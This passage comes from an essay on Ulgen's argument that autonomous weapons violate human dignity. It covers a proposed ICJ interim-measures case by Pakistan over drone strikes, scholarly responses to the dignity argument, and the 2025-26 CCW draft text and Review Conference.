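In the Nuclear Tests article, Ulgen proposes a way to get such a question before a court. She wants the ICJ to use interim measures, orders that protect the parties' rights until it can decide the case. On 22 June 1973, the court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped radioactive fallout on Australia or New Zealand, and told all three states not to aggravate the dispute.

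New Zealand had also argued on behalf of the wider world, citing the danger to peace, the environment and the health of future generations. Ulgen calls this a "world community interest" and thinks autonomous weapons raise one too. The Court declined to base its order on these claims, saying that the circumstances didn't appear to require it, and relied on the two countries' sovereignty over their territory. She takes this to mean that the Court didn't rule such claims out. She doesn't discuss another weakness of the precedent, which is that France kept testing in the atmosphere in 1973 and 1974, and the Court then dropped the cases because France had announced that it would stop.

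Her example is a possible claim by Pakistan against the United States over drone strikes. In 2013 the Peshawar High Court held that the strikes violated Pakistan's sovereignty and called on the government to complain to the United Nations. Pakistan would ask the ICJ to halt the strikes while the ICJ considered whether they were lawful.

To get an interim order, Pakistan would first have to show that the Court probably has jurisdiction over the main dispute. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua case. Ulgen therefore turns to the two countries' 1959 Treaty of Friendship and Commerce, which lets either side take disputes about its "interpretation or application" to the Court. She argues that drone strikes defeat the preamble's stated purpose of strengthening "the bonds of peace and friendship". If the United States tried to avoid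 the Court's jurisdiction by ending the treaty, it would have to give a year's notice.

Ulgen cites Nicaragua's success in using a similar treaty to establish jurisdiction, but the later judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities* creates a serious problem for her. Although the Court found that mining Nicaragua's ports undermined the whole spirit of the friendship treaty, it explained in paragraph 271 that a clause of this kind wouldn't by itself let it hear a claim that a state had defeated a treaty's purpose. It could hear Nicaragua's claim only because the United States had also accepted its jurisdiction in general, and Pakistan no longer has that second basis. The Court added in paragraph 273 that such a treaty promises friendship in the specific fields it covers, "not friendship in a vague general sense".

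Pakistan would therefore have to find a particular article that the strikes breached, and a commercial treaty is unlikely to contain a right not to be bombed. It would also face a difficulty on the merits, because former President Musharraf reportedly consented to some of the strikes. Ulgen replies that nobody has officially confirmed this and that the government in office when she wrote regarded the strikes as violations.

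Irreparable harm is the easiest part of the case to establish, because nobody can undo a death. Ulgen cites a study estimating that 280 strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2011 killed between 1,717 and 2,680 people, about 17 per cent of whom were not militants. Another study put the civilian share at 32 per cent for 2004 to 2010. She also includes the harm to people who live under the drones without knowing when or whom they will strike, which she calls an "unendurable situation". But an interim order can protect only rights that the Court might uphold in the main case, so the treaty is again a problem, because the right to life doesn't help Pakistan much if the Court can rule only on a treaty about commerce.

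The last requirement is urgency, which means a real and imminent risk of harm before the final judgment. Human rights bodies have been strict about this with nuclear weapons. When 6,588 Dutch citizens complained about plans to deploy nuclear cruise missiles in the Netherlands, the UN Human Rights Committee rejected the case because they faced no imminent violation of their right to life. Ulgen thinks robot weapons are different because the harm is immediate. That's fair for an active drone campaign, but American strikes in Pakistan peaked in 2010 and had fallen to a handful a year by 2016. If Pakistan challenged an autonomous weapon that no state has yet used, it would be in much the same position as the Dutch citizens.

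Pakistan could also win without the Court mentioning dignity. Human crews fly the drones in Ulgen's example, and an order to stop them could rest entirely on Pakistan's rights over its territory, as the 1973 orders rested on Australia's and New Zealand's. It would be more direct for the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on autonomous weapons, as it did on nuclear weapons. This would require no friendship treaty or American consent, though the opinion wouldn't be binding and the judges might split evenly again.

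## How the paper has been cited and where the dignity argument stands

Ulgen's argument has been discussed in academic journals but not in court. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2019), in the abstract of *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, names her as one of four writers who hold that autonomous weapons are against human dignity. The others are the philosopher Peter Asaro, the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, and Bonnie Docherty of the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch. Sharkey also discusses Ulgen's paper in three places in her text, and her summary includes points that aren't in Ulgen's abstract.

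Sharkey's summary mostly covers Ulgen's points about equality, the duty not to harm, and respect. It also reports that certain Hellfire missiles incinerate their victims, which adds to the suffering and humiliation, and that the continued threat of attack harms civilians psychologically.

American drones carry Hellfires, so Ulgen was apparently using piloted drones as evidence in 2016, before she rewrote her abstract to include them. Including them is a problem because a Hellfire burns a man the same way whether a pilot or a computer selected him, so this harm gives no reason to object to autonomy.

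Later in the article, Sharkey returns to equality and changes the argument slightly, writing that the weapons reduce equality "especially" because often only one side has them. That problem would shrink once both armies had the weapons, but the one Ulgen describes would remain, since each army would still be putting its own soldiers' lives above the enemy's.

### Sharkey's verdict

Sharkey sorts the objections to autonomous weapons into three types. Technical objections concern what the machines can do, above all whether they can comply with humanitarian law. Deontological objections, which are based on duty rather than results, hold that a human should make the decision to kill even if a machine could comply with the law. Sharkey includes dignity among the deontological objections. Consequentialist objections concern effects on peace, such as the danger that leaders will start wars more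 readily if they don't have to risk their own soldiers.

She finds the technical objections the most convincing. To explain them, she borrows the roboticist Noel Sharkey's distinction between an easy and a hard problem of proportionality. Software might solve the easy one, choosing the munition that would kill the fewest children near a school. The hard one is deciding whether the military advantage justifies any attack near the school, and she thinks this requires a responsible human commander.

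She accepts that autonomous weapons are against human dignity, but not that they are unique in this. She considers three views: that all war violates dignity, that any weapon causing extreme suffering does, and that "death by algorithm" crosses a special moral line. She cites Ulgen in support of the second, and Heyns, Docherty and Docherty's colleague Stephen Goose for the third. Ulgen's argument only partly fits the second view. What Ulgen wrote about burning and fear belongs there, but her demand for "human central thinking activities" belongs with the third.

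Sharkey concludes that campaigners shouldn't rely exclusively on dignity, partly because people disagree about what the word means. She gives the example of KAIST, a South Korean university. After scientists called for a boycott of KAIST, its president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The promise helped the campaign, but Sharkey points out that it was unclear what else the university had ruled out. It might have been all military research, or only weapons that break humanitarian law.

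### What Ulgen adds to Asaro and Heyns

By the time of the Riga conference, others had been making the dignity argument for several years. Asaro wrote in 2012 that humanitarian law presupposes human fighters, because its rules need interpreting in a way that the rules of chess don't. For instance, before treating a civilian as a lawful target, a soldier has to judge whether the civilian's actions cause enough harm, cause it directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. Asaro wanted states to add a principle that taking a life requires an informed and considered human judgment.

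Heyns raised the issue in 2013 as the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and later based his case on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. He argues that a person facing a machine can't appeal to the enemy's humanity. He also thinks the people on whose behalf the machine kills lose some of their own dignity, because they have given up a moral decision that was theirs to make.

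Ulgen agrees with both men about human judgment and, like Heyns before her, uses Kant. Her main additions are the claim that shielding one's own soldiers creates a hierarchy of dignity, and the attempt to ground dignity in the International Court of Justice's elementary considerations of humanity. Sharkey examines these additions less than the rest of the paper. She reports the first without testing it and doesn't discuss the second, although the phrase "elementary consideration of humanity" is in the title she cites.

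Petra Perišić, a law professor at the University of Rijeka, uses the paper more narrowly in her 2025 review of the debate. She cites it twice for Kant's idea of an unconditional worth that nobody can lose by behaving badly, and once for the claim that a machine killing by algorithm treats people as objects. She treats Ulgen as an authority on Kant and doesn't assess her reasoning. Like Sharkey, she cites the 2016 conference paper instead of the yearbook article, which had been out for about five years.

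### Whose dignity, and in what sense

Sharkey calls the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher the main critic of the dignity argument. In a 2016 chapter, Birnbacher complained of "inflationary" uses of the term, where it stands for the whole of morality, refers to the human species, or just expresses a strong emotion. He thinks dignity belongs to individuals and consists of a few minimum rights, including the rights not to be severely humiliated, to have some freedom of action, and not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends. He rejects Heyns's claim that giving machines the power to kill is demeaning in itself, because he thinks a machine that kills someone doesn't necessarily humiliate them.

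He does think autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity in another way. They are unpredictable, they may be bad at telling civilians from fighters, and usually only one side has them. People living under such a threat could suffer so much dread that it violates their dignity, much as torture does. Ulgen makes a similar argument about psychological harm. Neither argument applies only to autonomous weapons, since piloted drones can cause the same dread.

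Birnbacher leaves soldiers out of this, arguing that they know what war involves and may be able to opt out. That's unconvincing for conscripts, who may face prison if they refuse to fight. Perišić replies that on Kant's account every person has dignity, and that a soldier facing a machine is the weaker party. Her first point is enough to answer Birnbacher, but the second would apply equally to a rifleman facing a tank.

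Ariadna Pop, in a 2018 post on the Red Cross blog, doubts that "this violated his dignity" follows from "a machine decided to kill him" without further steps. If dignity comes from our capacity to make our own choices, then killing someone interferes with it, but so does any other use of force. Pop also considers the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea that dignity was once the rank of nobles and that modern societies extend it to everyone. On this view, being killed by something of lower rank, such as a machine, might be an insult, but Pop notes that opponents of autonomous weapons don't argue this. Ulgen doesn't either. She uses "status" to describe how an army ranks its own soldiers against the enemy's, a ranking that doesn't include the machine. Pop would leave dignity out of the debate until people agree on what it means.

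There is also a puzzle about how anyone can violate a dignity that nobody can lose. Sharkey illustrates it with concentration camps, where guards tried to strip prisoners of a dignity that we also say no one could take from them. She follows other writers in separating a permanent worth, which all people have equally, from kinds of dignity that treatment can raise or lower. Ulgen can easily accept this distinction. The enemy soldier keeps his worth, and the army wrongs him by ignoring it. Complaints about vagueness are therefore weaker against her than against campaigners who use the word loosely. But a clear definition doesn't prove her premise that respect requires a human mind behind each killing, and Pop finds that step missing.

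Rosert and Sauer reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Pop's. They advise campaigners to put dignity first, because an argument about machines' mistakes lasts only as long as the mistakes do. Recent history supports them. In 2018 Sharkey saw no good reason to expect that anyone could train machines to understand what is morally acceptable, and the software has improved a great deal since. The technical objections get weaker with each improvement, though they still have some force because better software doesn't guarantee that a weapon can reliably recognise a wounded man in smoke.

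Perišić also discusses a blunt reply to the dignity argument, which she takes from Rosert and Sauer's article: "when you are dead, you are dead". She answers that how people die matters in law, and so does what happens to them afterwards, since the law protects the bodies of the dead. This point is useful because it shows that an army can still owe something to an enemy it was entitled to kill. But a rule against mistreating corpses doesn't establish who must make the decision to kill.

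### What the draft treaty text says

Sharkey put the number of states in favour of a ban at 26 in 2018, up from Ulgen's nineteen in July 2017. More recent figures are much higher, but they count states that are ready to negotiate. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries joined a statement in September 2025 that the Group of Governmental Experts had a good enough draft to start negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries took this view. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition, counted 66 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons among them. A state can be ready to negotiate on this draft without favouring a ban, and the draft doesn't contain a general one.

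GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version the group took into 2026, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. This leaves out the Reaper, which Ulgen wants to include. The draft is stricter than her scheme in one respect, because a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human has set the parameters of the target, while her scheme might class it as semi-autonomous.

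The word "dignity" doesn't appear in this version. The closest provisions are a near copy of the Martens Clause, whose legal force is disputed, and a recommendation that states ensure "due regard for ethical considerations". Most of the prohibitions repeat existing law, such as the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on unnecessary suffering.

The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which sounds like Ulgen's view, but it does so for a different reason. It requires human judgment to ensure that the weapons comply with international law, so the reason would disappear if a machine could comply equally well by itself. For Ulgen, human judgment is part of what the army owes the person it kills, and a perfectly lawful machine would still fail to provide it.

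Human Rights Watch wanted the draft to go further. In a January 2026 statement, it asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and listed "the loss of human dignity" and algorithmic bias among the risks. Docherty repeated the request on 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), but said it could wait for the negotiations. She didn't mention dignity this time, probably for tactical reasons, since the group was in its last week and she was trying to stop states from weakening the text they had.

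Ulgen's paper should not be credited with bringing dignity into these statements. Docherty had already used the dignity argument in 2014, and a 2015 report from the UN's disarmament research institute put it at the core of concerns about these weapons. Neither of the 2026 statements cites Ulgen, although she has advised the group as an expert.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) also proposed a ban in August, on weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. This wording closely follows the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, which is a better precedent for Ulgen than the bans on poison and blinding lasers. The treaty forbids mines that are set off by their victims, but a soldier may still watch for the enemy and fire a similar charge by hand. The effect on the body can be the same, so a weapon's legality can already depend on whether a human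 operator fires it. However, states accepted that rule because mines were killing and maiming civilians, not out of respect for the soldiers who stepped on them.

A ban on targeting people with fully autonomous weapons would achieve most of what Ulgen wants in regulating them. It would protect the sentry as well as civilians, and states could sign it without agreeing about Kant's ethics.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

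According to a UN transcript, the group's chair told a later meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) complained that the report had dropped the reference to ethical considerations and covered only humanitarian law. Both changes made it harder to invoke dignity, which Heyns and Perišić treat as a matter of human rights.

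The Review Conference then met in Geneva for a week in November to decide what to do with the draft. More than 100 states wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. But the Convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

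Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, describes how the wording changed in his article *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

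States agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could be seen less positively. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States.

In Løvold's account, the dispute was over whether to have rules at all, and dignity played no part in it. The result also gives little support to Ulgen's view that a legal conviction was emerging among states. A large majority wanted new rules, but some states have been careful to deny that any exist yet. Türkiye, for example, stated for the record that references to human control set no new legal standards, according to a UN transcript.

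Løvold thinks that states serious about regulating the weapons will now have to do so outside the Convention. Supporters of the mine treaty did this, negotiating it separately after consensus talks produced too little. A similar treaty could prohibit the use of autonomous weapons to target people, and its preamble could give human dignity as the reason. It would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States never joined the mine treaty.
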